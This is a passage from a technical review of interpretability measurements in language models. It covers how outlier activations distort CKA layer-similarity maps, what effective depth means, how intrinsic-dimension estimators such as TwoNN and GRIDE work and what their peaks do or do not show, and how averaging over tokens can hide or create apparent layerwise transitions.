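The cosine similarity between two layers' covariance matrices differs from CKA because it compares entries of the state instead of tokens, and rotating one layer's states would change it. Like CKA, it gives large variances far more weight than small ones. Suppose a state has 5,000 uncorrelated entries with variance 1, and the variance of two of them jumps to 1,000 in one layer. The similarity between the states before and after the jump is 0.07, although the other 4,998 entries are unchanged. Later layers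 that keep the two outliers have a similarity of at least 0.99 with one another, even if the other entries take completely new values, as long as those entries stay uncorrelated with variances near 1. The map would show a sharp edge followed by a block.

With the two outlier dimensions removed, Pythia 12B's map showed the smooth drift that motivated the tuned lens. The block's edge marks a change in those two dimensions, while most of the representation keeps drifting smoothly across it. The abrupt appearance of the outliers is still a real change in the model. Belrose and colleagues note earlier work in which ablating such a direction drastically harmed performance. Tuned-lens translators also did worse when trained on a layer with the outliers and tested on a layer without them than the other way round.

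Large activations dominate the variance in other models too. Li and Subramani report that the GPT-2 models and Qwen2.5-1.5B have very large activations in their middle layers, up to about 8,000 in the Qwen model. At those depths, one or two components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance. In Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, activations grow gradually to only 30 or 40, and explaining that much variance takes hundreds of components at any depth. A CKA map of a GPT-2 model may therefore mostly reflect one or two components.

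A high score also doesn't mean that two layers do the same work. *LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the layers of two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. CKA averaged 0.98 across the middle layers, although the larger model solved 83 per cent of a set of maths problems and the smaller one 24 per cent. With the Jacobian lens, the smaller model's answers became readable gradually from layer 12, while the larger model's stayed unreadable until 63 per cent of its depth. A few dimensions with very large activations had dominated the raw scores. Masking them brought the best-matching layers closer to the same relative depth, but layers 16 to 26 of the larger model were still not the best match for any layer of the smaller one.

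### The blocks behind the four stages

Lad and colleagues interpret the blocks in their CKA maps of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B as a sign that computation happens in stages, with adjacent layers doing the same kind of computation. They computed the scores with unbiased CKA on the last token of Pile texts of up to 512 tokens, using a batch size of 128.

The unbiased version matters a great deal with so few tokens. According to *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), the usual estimator inflates similarity in small samples, while the unbiased one gives a score near zero when agreement is no better than chance. For unrelated random states with d entries and n samples, the usual estimator gives about d/(d + n). Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, measured 0.093 for random states with 1,024 entries and 10,000 samples, which matches this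 formula. By the same formula, unrelated random layers with GPT-2 XL's 1,600 entries would score about 0.93 on 128 tokens.

The estimator also removes the effect of a single outlier token, but not of a group. It leaves out each token's dot product with itself, so one huge state that is perpendicular to all the others adds nothing. If two or more huge states point the same way, their dot products with one another remain. Suppose two layers share only one direction, along which a few of the 128 tokens have the value 20 and the rest have 0. As before, each layer also has 20 unrelated components of variance 1.

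| Tokens with the value 20 | Approximate unbiased CKA |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.96 |

Five tokens, 4 per cent of the batch, are enough to make two almost unrelated layers look nearly the same. The similarity score also depends heavily on how many such tokens the batch contains. The ResNet studies used the unbiased estimator too, but the dominant images still produced blocks.

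Taking only the last token excludes the massive activation on the first token, which causes most of the "compression" stage, but it doesn't exclude outliers at other positions. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found outliers on starting tokens and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. A text shorter than 512 tokens will often end with a full stop. These outliers are concentrated in early layers, persist through the middle and shrink in the final layers, so they alone could produce a block in the middle of a map. Other outlier dimensions take extreme values on most inputs, so no choice of token avoids them. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* reports such dimensions in the last layer of many models. However, only their variation between tokens affects CKA, because subtracting the column means removes any constant part.

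The blocks in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 2.8B therefore show that adjacent layers have similar dominant components, but not that those layers perform the same kind of computation. Recomputing the maps without the dominant components, as in the ResNet studies, would show how much of the block structure depends on them.

### Similarity from accumulation alone

The unbiased estimator doesn't correct for the residual stream's accumulation either. Gahtan and colleagues measured how much similarity this produces. They first average CKA over all pairs of layers that are k layers apart, which gives a similarity autocorrelation ρ(k). For a model with L layers, they then define its effective depth as

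D = L / (1 + 2 Σ_k (1 − k/L) · ρ(k))

where k runs from 1 to L − 1. This is the same as dividing 1 by the average value of the whole CKA map. If all the layers are identical, the average is 1 and so is D. If they are all unrelated, only the diagonal contributes and D equals L.

The baseline for comparison follows the null model of growing activations, in which every layer adds an equally large update unrelated to all earlier ones. The CKA between state i and a later state j is then i/j, the square of the cosine in that model. The effective depth is 2L/(L + 1), which is always less than 2. A 48-layer model whose layers all make new, equally large updates would have an effective depth of only 1.96 and an average score of 0.51 on its map.

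The bright region of such a map widens with depth, even though the map contains no stages. State 10 scores at least 0.9 only with states 9 to 11, while state 40 does so with states 36 to 44. The late layers therefore look more like a block than the early ones. The boundary score from *Surfing the Activation Wave* would fall steadily from about 0.9 at the first layer boundary to 0.09 at the last, which would make the start of the model look like a major transition.

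Gahtan and colleagues computed the effective depth of sixteen language models on 10,000 passages of web text, averaging the states of all tokens in each passage. In fifteen models, effective depth was 21 to 44 per cent below the reference, so their layers are more alike than they would be if the updates were unrelated. Giving the reference each model's measured update sizes and starting state didn't close the gap. When the measured similarity between updates was also included, the reference's effective depth was lower than the real model's in all sixteen cases. Gahtan and colleagues conclude that the extra similarity comes largely from correlated updates, and that a low effective depth isn't evidence of unused layers.

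The exception was Gemma-3-12b, which was 18 per cent above the reference. Its first token's state grew to 11 times the usual size. Scaling every token's state to the same length before averaging moved Gemma to 34 per cent below the reference, and moved Llama 3.1 8B from 24 to 41 per cent below. The tokens with very large states had made the layers in these models look less alike, the opposite of the effect of dominant images in ResNets. Removing the leading component also left all sixteen models below the reference, so their extra similarity doesn't come from that component alone.

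They also measured copies of the models with random weights, which can't have learned any stages. Their effective depths convert to the following average scores on the CKA map.

| Model | Layers | Reference (unrelated updates) | Random weights | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

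Gahtan and colleagues emphasise that trained and random models have similar effective depths, which never differ by more than 0.018 when divided by the number of layers. But converting the same results to average similarity shows that training had a large effect, making Qwen's layers much more alike and Llama's much less. A bright map is therefore poor evidence of learned structure unless a random-weight copy of the same model has a darker map.

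The effective depth can't show whether a boundary exists or where it is. If a model has two equal blocks, with a similarity of 1 between layers in the same block and 0 between layers in different blocks, its average similarity is 0.5 and its effective depth is 2. The 48-layer reference without stages has nearly the same effective depth, 1.96.

### What a block may still show

A block can still indicate which layers a model can do without. When Nguyen and colleagues deleted layers from a ResNet one after another, accuracy barely changed while they were removing layers inside the block. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar relationship in language models, where substituting a layer changed the loss more if the layer had a low average CKA with the others. The layers where representations changed most were also the same across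 datasets, but differed between models. This makes it less likely that a few odd texts produced the pattern, although an outlier dimension that is active on most texts would produce an equally stable one.

There is some independent evidence for where a block's outer edges fall. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) mapped layer similarity in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama. In all three, the middle layers formed a block, and the first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest. This agrees with Lad and colleagues' finding that deleting layers did the most damage near the ends of the network. The paper infers that the middle layers are highly redundant, but CKA alone can't establish that, as the two Qwen3 models show.

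An edge in the middle of the network is much harder to interpret, because the deletions don't reveal a boundary there. The edge could mark a change in most of what the layers represent, or only the layer where one large component appears or fades. A map of the updates F_l would be more useful here than a map of the states, because updates don't contain the accumulated stream. Gahtan and colleagues list the average CKA between adjacent updates for six models. It ranges from 0.60 to 0.85, lower than the scores for adjacent states.

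## Does a peak in intrinsic dimension mark a processing phase?

A peak in intrinsic dimension marks a learned change in how a model spreads out its states, but there is only weak evidence that it marks a phase with a definite beginning and end. In most language models, the estimated dimension rises over the early layers, peaks somewhere in the middle and falls again. This hump is absent before training and nearly vanishes on scrambled text. However, researchers set its edges by convention, its height depends on the sample of text, and the estimators do not return the true dimension of the activations.

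Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. Points on a sheet of paper have an intrinsic dimension of 2, even if the sheet is crumpled in three-dimensional space. A model's states at one layer are points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but estimates usually put their intrinsic dimension in the tens.

### Estimating dimension from neighbour distances

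The TwoNN estimator, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses only the distances r_1 and r_2 from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that the points around it fill d dimensions evenly. The volume of a ball of radius r is proportional to r^d. Given r_2, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere inside the ball of radius r_2, so it lies within a fraction u of that radius with probability u^d. For the ratio μ = r_2 / r_1, this means that

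P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

The logarithm of μ then has an average of 1/d, and N points give the estimate

d ≈ N / Σ ln μ_i

If four points have ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0, the natural logarithms of the ratios add up to 1.38, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.38, or 2.9. Replacing each ratio with its square root halves the logarithms and doubles the estimate to 5.8. Ratios closer to 1 therefore give a higher estimate. In twenty dimensions, the second-nearest neighbour is typically about 5 per cent farther away than the nearest.

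GRIDE, the estimator used in most recent work on language models, extends this to more distant neighbours. In d dimensions, a ball with 2^(1/d) times the radius holds about twice as many points, so the 64th neighbour should be about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the 32nd. That factor is 1.41 in two dimensions, 1.07 in ten and 1.035 in twenty. GRIDE finds the d that best fits such ratios across all the points.

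The choice of neighbours sets the scale at which dimension is measured. For example, points scattered through a thick, coiled wire fill three dimensions at distances smaller than the wire's thickness. At larger distances the wire looks one-dimensional, until the neighbourhood reaches the next coil and the estimate rises again. Researchers therefore try several scales and look for a range where the estimate is stable.

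### The high-dimensional abstraction phase

The best-known interpretation of the hump comes from Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They studied OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, all with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per state. From each of three datasets (novels, the Pile and Wikipedia), they drew 50,000 sequences of 20 tokens, split them into sets of 10,000 and kept only the last token's state. Their GRIDE estimates typically compared the distances to each state's 32nd and 64th nearest neighbours, and halving or doubling these ranks hardly changed the curves.

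In four of the models, the high-dimensional stretch began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. All five models also had a second peak near the output. It was usually lower than the first, but in OLMo it was just as high.

Two controls link the hump to learning. When Cheng and colleagues shuffled the words of each dataset, the estimated dimension stayed low at every layer. Shuffling preserves word frequencies, so the sequences still ended in the same mix of words, and that mix can't explain the difference. They sometimes used a different scale for shuffled text, such as the 16th neighbour instead of the 64th for Llama on Wikipedia, which makes the heights harder to compare exactly. In Pythia, the hump also grew and sharpened during training.

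They link the peak to three functions, the first of which is linguistic abstraction. Around the start of the peak, small MLP probes became worse at recovering a sentence's length or recognising particular words in it. Within the peak, probe performance levelled off on more abstract tasks, which were detecting two swapped neighbouring words, two clauses in the wrong order, or a noun or verb replaced by a random one.

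The match is weak evidence in most of the models, because many curves would level off somewhere within a peak that covers nearly half of the layers. OPT is a better test. Its peak starts about ten layers later, its probe curves also level off later, and its accuracy on sentence length starts to fall clearly only where the peak begins.

The next function is transfer to other tasks. Linear classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments reached their final accuracy within the peak. Like the abstract probes, they stayed accurate in later layers, so these tasks may show where a phase begins but not where it ends.

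For the third function, prediction between models, Cheng and colleagues used a measure called information imbalance. For each of N points, it takes the nearest neighbour in one set of states, A, and finds that neighbour's rank by distance in another set, B:

Δ(A → B) = (2/N) × (average rank in B)

With 10,000 points, an average rank of 50 gives a score of 0.01, and unrelated states score about 1. Layers inside the peaks of different models predicted each other's neighbours well, even though OPT's peak comes much deeper than the others. This is good evidence that the peak identifies corresponding layers better than depth alone. Some layers outside the peaks also matched well. Pythia and OPT, which had the highest dimensions, predicted the other models' neighbours better than those models predicted theirs.

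The function that researchers assign to the peak can depend on their method. Cheng and colleagues report that Valeriani and colleagues, studying image and protein transformers in 2023, found that semantic information accumulated while the dimension was falling. Cheng and colleagues' own results may differ partly because they used the last token and trained probes, whereas the earlier study averaged over all tokens and tested for meaning with nearest neighbours.

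### Earlier peaks and brain recordings

Models with an earlier peak also predicted text better. Across the 15 combinations of model and dataset, Cheng and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.65 (p = 0.01) between the onset of the peak and surprisal, the negative log probability that a model gives to the actual next token. Higher peaks were also associated with lower surprisal, but the correlation was weaker (−0.46, p = 0.09).

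These 15 combinations provide much weaker evidence than the p-value suggests, because each model's onset was nearly the same on all three datasets. That leaves only about five onsets to compare. With five independent points, a rank correlation of at least 0.7 in either direction occurs by chance nearly a quarter of the time.

Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, compared the hump with brain activity recorded while three people listened to 20 hours of podcasts in a scanner. For each layer of Pythia-6.9B and three sizes of OPT, they trained a linear map from the model's states to the activity in each small region of the brain. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted brain activity better, with average correlations across layers of 0.85 to 0.96.

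Layer 17 of OPT-1.3B predicted brain activity best, and the tuned lens's next-token loss began to fall sharply at the same layer. Cheng and Antonello interpret this as a transition from abstraction to prediction, but the transition was more gradual in Pythia.

Any two curves that rise and fall once will correlate strongly if they peak at similar layers, so a high correlation doesn't show that one property depends on the other. The changes during training are more convincing evidence. Over nine checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, the two peaks moved before settling at layer 13, which rules out a fixed effect of layer position.

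The correlation also depended on how dimension was measured. The participation ratio, a linear measure dominated by the directions with the most variance, gave correlations of 0.82 to 0.94 in the OPT models but −0.05 in Pythia. Outlier dimensions like those in Pythia 12B may explain the difference.

### The estimate is not the true dimension

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, argue that the rising estimates cannot track the true dimension. Their proof concerns Lipschitz maps, which stretch the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor L. Such a map sends everything within distance r of a point to within L·r of the point's image. The dimension at a point x is

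d(x) = limit, as r → 0, of log P(ball of radius r around x) / log r

so it measures how quickly the probability in a ball shrinks with its radius. Stretching by a fixed factor can't make that probability shrink at a higher power of r. The parts of a neural network are nearly all Lipschitz, with standard attention qualifying only for bounded inputs. The true dimension can therefore fall or stay the same from layer to layer, but it can't rise. A layer can coil or stretch an infinitely thin wire, but the wire remains one-dimensional.

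Estimates rise in the early layers of both image networks and language models, so the estimators' bias can't be consistent. In simulations with a known dimension, TwoNN and a related estimator also underestimated the dimension by more as its true value increased.

The proof doesn't fully apply to the curves that Cheng and colleagues measured, because it concerns a layer's complete state and they used only the last token's vector. That vector's dimension could rise as attention brings in information from other tokens, which is also why a perfect probe on one token can improve with depth.

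Schulte and Rügamer also argue that a finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, so the possible states at any layer form a countable set, which has dimension zero. The strict definition of dimension is therefore no use for text, and an estimate from real prompts can only describe how the states spread out at a chosen scale.

To find out what drives the estimates, they ran 10,000 Wikipedia passages through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which moved their ratio towards 1. For example, if distances of 10 and 12 both grow by 10, the ratio drops from 1.2 to 1.1, and the TwoNN estimate rises from 5.5 to 10.5. In later layers, the farther distances grew slightly faster, and the estimate fell a little.

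Schulte and Rügamer rule out the size of the state vector as a cause, because it is 4,096 at every layer. They also rule out cosine similarity, because it barely changed with depth, averaging about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral and 0.8 in Pythia. They point instead to the growing norms of the states, which follow nearly the same curve as the neighbour distances.

Growing norms can't raise the estimate by themselves, however, because doubling every state doubles all the distances and leaves their ratios unchanged. If all states at a layer have the same norm, two states with cosine c are |h| · √(2 − 2c) apart, and the norm cancels out of the ratio:

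μ = √((1 − c_2) / (1 − c_1))

If every state's cosines with its two nearest neighbours fall from 0.90 and 0.88 at one layer to 0.80 and 0.78 at a later one, the estimate rises from 11 to 21 whatever the norms are. The average cosine over all pairs could still stay near 0.2, because a state's 64 nearest neighbours make up less than 1 per cent of the 10,000 passages. A flat average therefore doesn't rule out a change in the angles between close neighbours.

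Their more useful finding is that the estimates closely follow the same kind of entropy that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues used to define their compression stage. Over the tokens of a single text, this entropy collapses in the middle layers, but over the last tokens of many texts, it instead rises in the early layers and falls later, like the estimated dimension. The same middle layers can therefore look compressed or expanded, depending on which states the researcher compares.

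### Comparing contexts or comparing words

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, found that the estimated intrinsic dimension depends on how many different words the sampled texts end with. Baroni and Macocco also worked on the abstraction-phase paper. In Qwen3-8B, nouns seemed to have a higher dimension than prepositions at nearly every layer, but the noun sample contained over 2,600 different words and the preposition sample about 43. When both samples had 25 words and 400 texts per word, the order reversed.

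States of the same word in different contexts tend to cluster together. If N texts end in n different words, each word has m = N/n texts. GRIDE estimates dimension from the ratio of the distances between a state and its neighbours of rank k and k/2. If k is smaller than m, both neighbours can come from the same word's cluster, and the estimate measures how context changes that word. If k/2 is at least m, both neighbours must lie outside the cluster, and the estimate measures how words differ from one another. With 10,000 texts and k = 64, the switch from the first case to the second begins at about 156 different words and ends at about 312. Osman and colleagues tested eight models, and the formula predicted the switch correctly in all of them.

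Ordinary text mixes the two cases. If "the" makes up about 4.5 per cent of the words, around 450 of 10,000 random sequences end in it, which is enough to fill a neighbourhood of 64. A rare word may end only one sequence, so all of that sequence's neighbours end in other words. Cheng and colleagues' curves probably average over both kinds of neighbourhood.

The hump in the middle layers appeared in both regimes, so the word mix probably didn't cause it. A second, sharper peak in the last layers appeared only around the switch. Osman and colleagues consider it an artefact, because same-word clusters loosen in late layers and the estimator then starts comparing different words. The second peak that Cheng and colleagues saw near the output may partly have the same cause.

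*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) describes another distortion, in the table of input embeddings. Two rows of length 10 at right angles are about 14 apart, but a row of length 0.1 is only about 10 from each of them. A few very short rows can therefore be the nearest neighbours of nearly every other row, at almost equal distances. If the two nearest neighbours of each row are 9.95 and 10.00 away, TwoNN gives a dimension of about 200.

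In Pythia's embedding tables, the intrinsic dimension estimated from five nearest neighbours rose from 27 in the 160M model to 122 in the 12B model. When Quemy removed the shortest tenth of the rows or scaled all rows to the same length, the estimate was between about 10 and 17 at every model size. Removing a random tenth of the rows raised the estimates slightly.

This result concerns the input table, not the layers above it, so it doesn't explain the hump. But the same distortion would affect any layer where some states are much shorter than the rest. Cheng and colleagues used plain Euclidean distances, so scaling the states to equal length and repeating the estimates would be a simple way to check for it.

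### A hump or a phase

Other studies find a similar hump with different states and tasks. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) measured 28 open models on multiple-choice questions. The hump was clear in the MLP outputs and more gradual in the residual stream. Its peak usually came at or just before the layer where the model's predictions, projected onto the vocabulary, became confident. Researchers can therefore interpret the same hump as a sign of linguistic abstraction or of a forming decision, depending on the study.

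*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) measured intrinsic dimension in six smaller models at every token position, not only the last. It calls the profile across layers an "hourglass", although the dimension is highest in the middle layers.

| Study | Models | States | Location of the peak | Height of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Five, 6.7–8B parameters | Last token of 20-token sequences | About layers 6–20 of 32; 17–23 in OPT | Tens, highest in Pythia and OPT |
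| Cheng and Antonello | Pythia-6.9B | Last token of 20-word sequences | Layer 13 of 32 | Grows during training |
| Joshi and colleagues | 28 open models | Last token of multiple-choice prompts | Tends to be earlier in larger models | Varies by model family |
| Osman and colleagues | Eight, 410M–12B parameters | Chosen final words | Central layers | Varies with the number of final words |
| Mabrok | Six, 124M–1.5B parameters | All tokens, about 1,800 states | Middle layers | 19–22 with TwoNN |

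The peak heights are difficult to compare. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak grew with model size in three Pythia models from 2.8B to 12B. Mabrok, using far fewer points and a different estimator, found almost the same height in models that differ twelvefold in size. Estimators underestimate higher dimensions by more, so a small sample could make unequal peaks look alike.

The locations agree better, but a peak in the middle layers doesn't establish a boundary. Cheng and colleagues end the peak at the inflection point after the maximum, where the curve is falling fastest, and start it at the same height on the way up. This rule gives a start and an end to any smooth hump. If the dimension followed a bell curve centred on layer 13 with a standard deviation of 6.5 layers, the rule would give a phase from about layer 6 or 7 to layer 19 or 20, even though no single layer would change the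 dimension by more than a tenth of its peak height.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model "undergoes a phase transition" instead of gradually refining its representations. The shuffled-text control and the hump's growth during training support the view that the hump is learned, and the late peak in OPT supports a link between the hump and what probes can read. Both could be true without an abrupt change. The best evidence for an abrupt change is the sudden fall in the tuned lens's loss at layer 17 of OPT-1.3B, but the corresponding change in Pythia was gradual.

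All of these links are also correlations between curves. Cheng and colleagues propose two more direct tests, ablating layers and constraining the dimension of particular layers during language processing. If limiting the dimension in the middle layers damaged syntactic and semantic processing more than the same limit elsewhere, the hump would have a function of its own.

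## Can averaging over tokens and prompts hide or create a transition?

Averaging can do both. If each token's prediction switches in a single layer, but that layer differs between tokens, the average rises smoothly and hides the switches. Averaging can also make layers seem to specialise when they don't. In one comparison of maths solutions with encyclopedia articles, early layers seemed to matter more for maths, but the effect came from how the model predicted blank spaces. Most of the evidence for stages consists of averages, including lens curves over a million tokens and intrinsic dimensions estimated from 10,000 texts.

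### A ramp made of steps

Suppose a token's prediction is wrong before its settling layer S, where the lens's top guess becomes final, and right from then on. Average accuracy after layer l is then

accuracy(l) = share of tokens with S ≤ l

which is the cumulative distribution of settling layers. The gain at each layer is the share of tokens that settle there. The table shows four equal groups of tokens that settle at layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. The last column describes a different model, in which the probability of the right answer rises gradually and equally for every token.

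| After layer | Group settling at 3 | Group settling at 6 | Group settling at 9 | Group settling at 12 | Average | Every token in the gradual model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two models have the same average at these layers, but at layer 6 half the tokens in the first model are at 0 per cent and half are at 100, while every token in the gradual model is at 50. The four-group average would stay flat between the listed layers, but in real models the settling layers are spread across the depth of the model, which fills in the gaps. In GPT-2 small, for example, Balogh found that "Lincoln" follows "Abraham" from layer 0, while "moon" overtakes "planet" only at layer 10.

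The prediction for a real token can also be right at one layer and wrong by the end. In Balogh's tuned-lens results, the prediction was right after at least one layer for 47 per cent of tokens, but right at the end for only 39 per cent. A flat stretch in an average can therefore hide gains and losses that cancel out.

The same problem arises when researchers plot a model's progress over training instead of depth. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tracked the loss on individual tokens while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average loss fell smoothly, but the loss on a typical token stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short interval and then stayed on a lower plateau. Loss on the same tokens dropped at similar times in three independent runs, so the timing was not just noise.

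Wang and colleagues shifted the curves so that all the drops lined up, and the drops had similar shapes. The slope of the average is then a sum of copies of one pulse, each shifted to the time when a token drops. Applied to depth, this gives a simple rule. If all tokens switch in the same direction and with the same shape, and widths are standard deviations,

(width of the average)² = (spread of switching layers)² + (width of one token's switch)²

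If the layers at which tokens switch have a spread of 4 layers, the averaged curve has a width of 4.0 layers when every switch is instantaneous and 4.1 when each switch has a width of 1 layer. No published curve is precise enough to distinguish these two widths. An averaged curve that rises within one or two layers is much more informative, because the individual tokens must switch quickly and at nearly the same depth to produce it.

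Averaging can hide a sudden transition, a problem psychologists faced long before transformers existed. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, Krechevsky insisted in the 1930s that researchers study animals one at a time. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect accuracy, but at different times. The group's average improved gradually, although no individual learner did.

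### Measures that turn a slope into a jump

Top-1 accuracy can have the opposite effect, making a gradual change look abrupt, because it depends only on which token ranks first. In the two-token model, it jumped halfway through the layers even though the margin between the two tokens' scores changed steadily.

A settling layer describes each token by a single number, so a plot of settled and unsettled tokens contains a step for every token, even in a model that converges smoothly. Settling layers can show when predictions become final and how much this varies, but not whether the change is abrupt.

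Measures that track only the top prediction can place the point where it settles too late or too early. If the final probabilities of two tokens are 41 and 40 per cent, a tiny change in the last layer can swap them, and the prediction then counts as settling at the end. A token that stays on top while its probability climbs from 10 to 90 per cent counts as settled before the climb begins. For this reason, *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026), which tests whether protein models use their depth as language models do, plots the KL divergence from the final distribution alongside the share of top predictions that match the final one.

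Another definition uses the whole distribution. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), a token settles at the first layer where the divergence from the final distribution falls below a fixed threshold. Near-ties matter less here, but the settling layer depends on the threshold. If the divergence starts at 8 and halves at every layer, the token settles at layer 4 with a threshold of 1, at layer 7 with 0.1 and at layer 10 with 0.01.

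Aligning the curves on each token's own transition may undo the averaging, but the criterion used to date the transition also selects the data. Smith and Ell credit the idea of alignment to Hayes, who proposed lining up learners at the moment they reach a criterion and then looking backwards. A learner can't have scored above the criterion just before reaching it, or the researcher would have dated the transition earlier, and can't have scored below it just afterwards.

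Aligning tokens on their settling layers, where the lens's prediction begins to match the final one and stays that way, can create a step in the average even when the earlier predictions are random. Suppose that at every layer except the last, a lens shows either the final prediction or a rival at random, with equal chances. Two or more layers before settling, the lens's prediction matches the final one 50 per cent of the time. One layer before, it never does, because otherwise the token would have settled sooner. From the settling layer on, it always does. The aligned average therefore jumps from 0 to 100 per cent in one layer.

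Alignment can still be useful if researchers measure the size of this artefact. Smith and Ell's human volunteers went from 56 to 97 per cent accuracy within a single block of six trials. To check the jump, Smith and Ell simulated 676 pairs of true accuracies before and after the transition, 10,000 times each, using the same criterion. For jumps as large as the human one, the observed and true sizes were almost identical. A study of depth could run the same kind of simulation, or find each token's switching layer in one trained copy of a model and use it to align the curves from another copy.

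### Do models settle the top token first, then the second?

The best-known claim of discrete steps in single tokens comes from Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) in *Looking Beyond The Top-1*. They call the point where the top-ranked token stops changing across layers a saturation event, and they define the same event for lower ranks. They used the logit lens to measure saturation of the top five tokens in GPT-2 XL on 60,000 tokens of news text.

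On average, the tokens saturated in the order of their final rank. Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through separate tasks, first fixing the top token and then the next one. They argue that these discrete transitions challenge the iterative-inference view, in which layers gradually refine a prediction.

Smooth refinement can produce the same order. Leads usually shrink further down a ranking, because more tokens have low scores. Suppose the error in every lead is at most 8 at layer 0 and halves at each layer.

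| Final place | Lead over the next place | First layer where the error is smaller than the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 6 |

Each rank settles one layer after the rank above it, even though every score converges at the same rate and the model never changes task. This explanation would also fit the paper's most surprising result, that a GPT-2 XL with random weights also settles its top four tokens in order. Lioubashevski and colleagues conclude that the order is inherent to the architecture, in which case it can't be evidence of a learned stage.

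They also trained a classifier to tell from a hidden state which task the model was working on. Its accuracy was 91 per cent in the trained model (chance was 20 per cent) and 86 per cent in the random one (chance was 33 per cent). But hidden states would differ depending on whether the top token has a secure lead, so the classifier could succeed even if the model never switched between tasks.

In a causal test, Lioubashevski and colleagues took pairs of tokens from the same text for which GPT-2 XL settled on the same prediction at very different depths. In one pair, it settled on "artist" at layer 25 after "wanted" and at layer 40 after "the". They copied the early-settling token's state from layer 25 into layer 26 of the late-settling token and checked whether the late one now settled there. States from the settling layer or later often made the late token settle early, while states from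 before the settling layer almost never did. The results resembled a step function, which the researchers interpret as a switch that stays on.

Much of this step follows from the definition of settling. Suppose the remaining layers simply continue the computation from the copied state. A state from after the settling layer will then keep its top token to the end. A state from several layers earlier must still change its top token, or its own run would have settled sooner. The test does show that the copied state largely carries the prediction, but it doesn't show a switch, because a smoothly converging model would give a similar result.

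### How late tokens settle in six models

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens to measure settling layers in six open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each model continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, always choosing the most probable next token. The share of tokens that settled in the top quarter of the layers ranged from 33 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B to 85 per cent in the reasoning model gpt-oss-20B, and was more than half in five of the six models.

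The average divergence from the final output fell gradually with depth, but the distribution of settling depths is more informative. In five models, the mean settling depth was lower than the median, so a minority of tokens settled early while most settled near the top. In gpt-oss-20B, the median was 87 per cent of the way through the model. This late settling also matters for the ordered-saturation result, because Lioubashevski and colleagues kept only tokens whose top prediction had settled by 85 per cent of the depth. The same rule would discard around half or more of gpt-oss-20B's tokens.

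The comparison between models is less reliable. The logit lens can show a prediction later than it forms, and the delay can differ between models. The models also generated their own text, some of it degenerate. In one run of 2,048 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B fell into a short cycle and used only 45 distinct tokens, while one of the other models used 648. An average over such a run counts the same few predictions repeatedly, which may partly explain why Llama's predictions settled unusually early.

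Hu also looked at how individual predictions narrow with depth. The entropy of the lens's distribution first rises and then falls. For gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, the falling part fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve after rescaling, with a median per-token R² (the share of variation the curve accounts for) of about 0.91. Entropy falls in the middle layers, before the top prediction settles, so Hu suggests that the distribution concentrates first and the model settles on a token afterwards.

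A good logistic fit doesn't make the change abrupt. In

1 / (1 + e^(−k(l − m)))

the midpoint is layer m, and the curve goes from 12 to 88 per cent over 4/k layers. That is one layer if k is 4 and ten layers if k is 0.4, and both curves can fit their data equally well. Only the fitted values of k would show whether single tokens change sharply, and rescaling can remove exactly that information.

The entropy measure may also exaggerate the S shape. Hu computed it from the 256 most probable tokens at each layer, so it can't exceed 8 bits, whereas a uniform distribution over Qwen3-8B's vocabulary would have about 17 bits. If the true entropy starts well above 8 bits, the measured curve will look flat until the true entropy falls below that limit.

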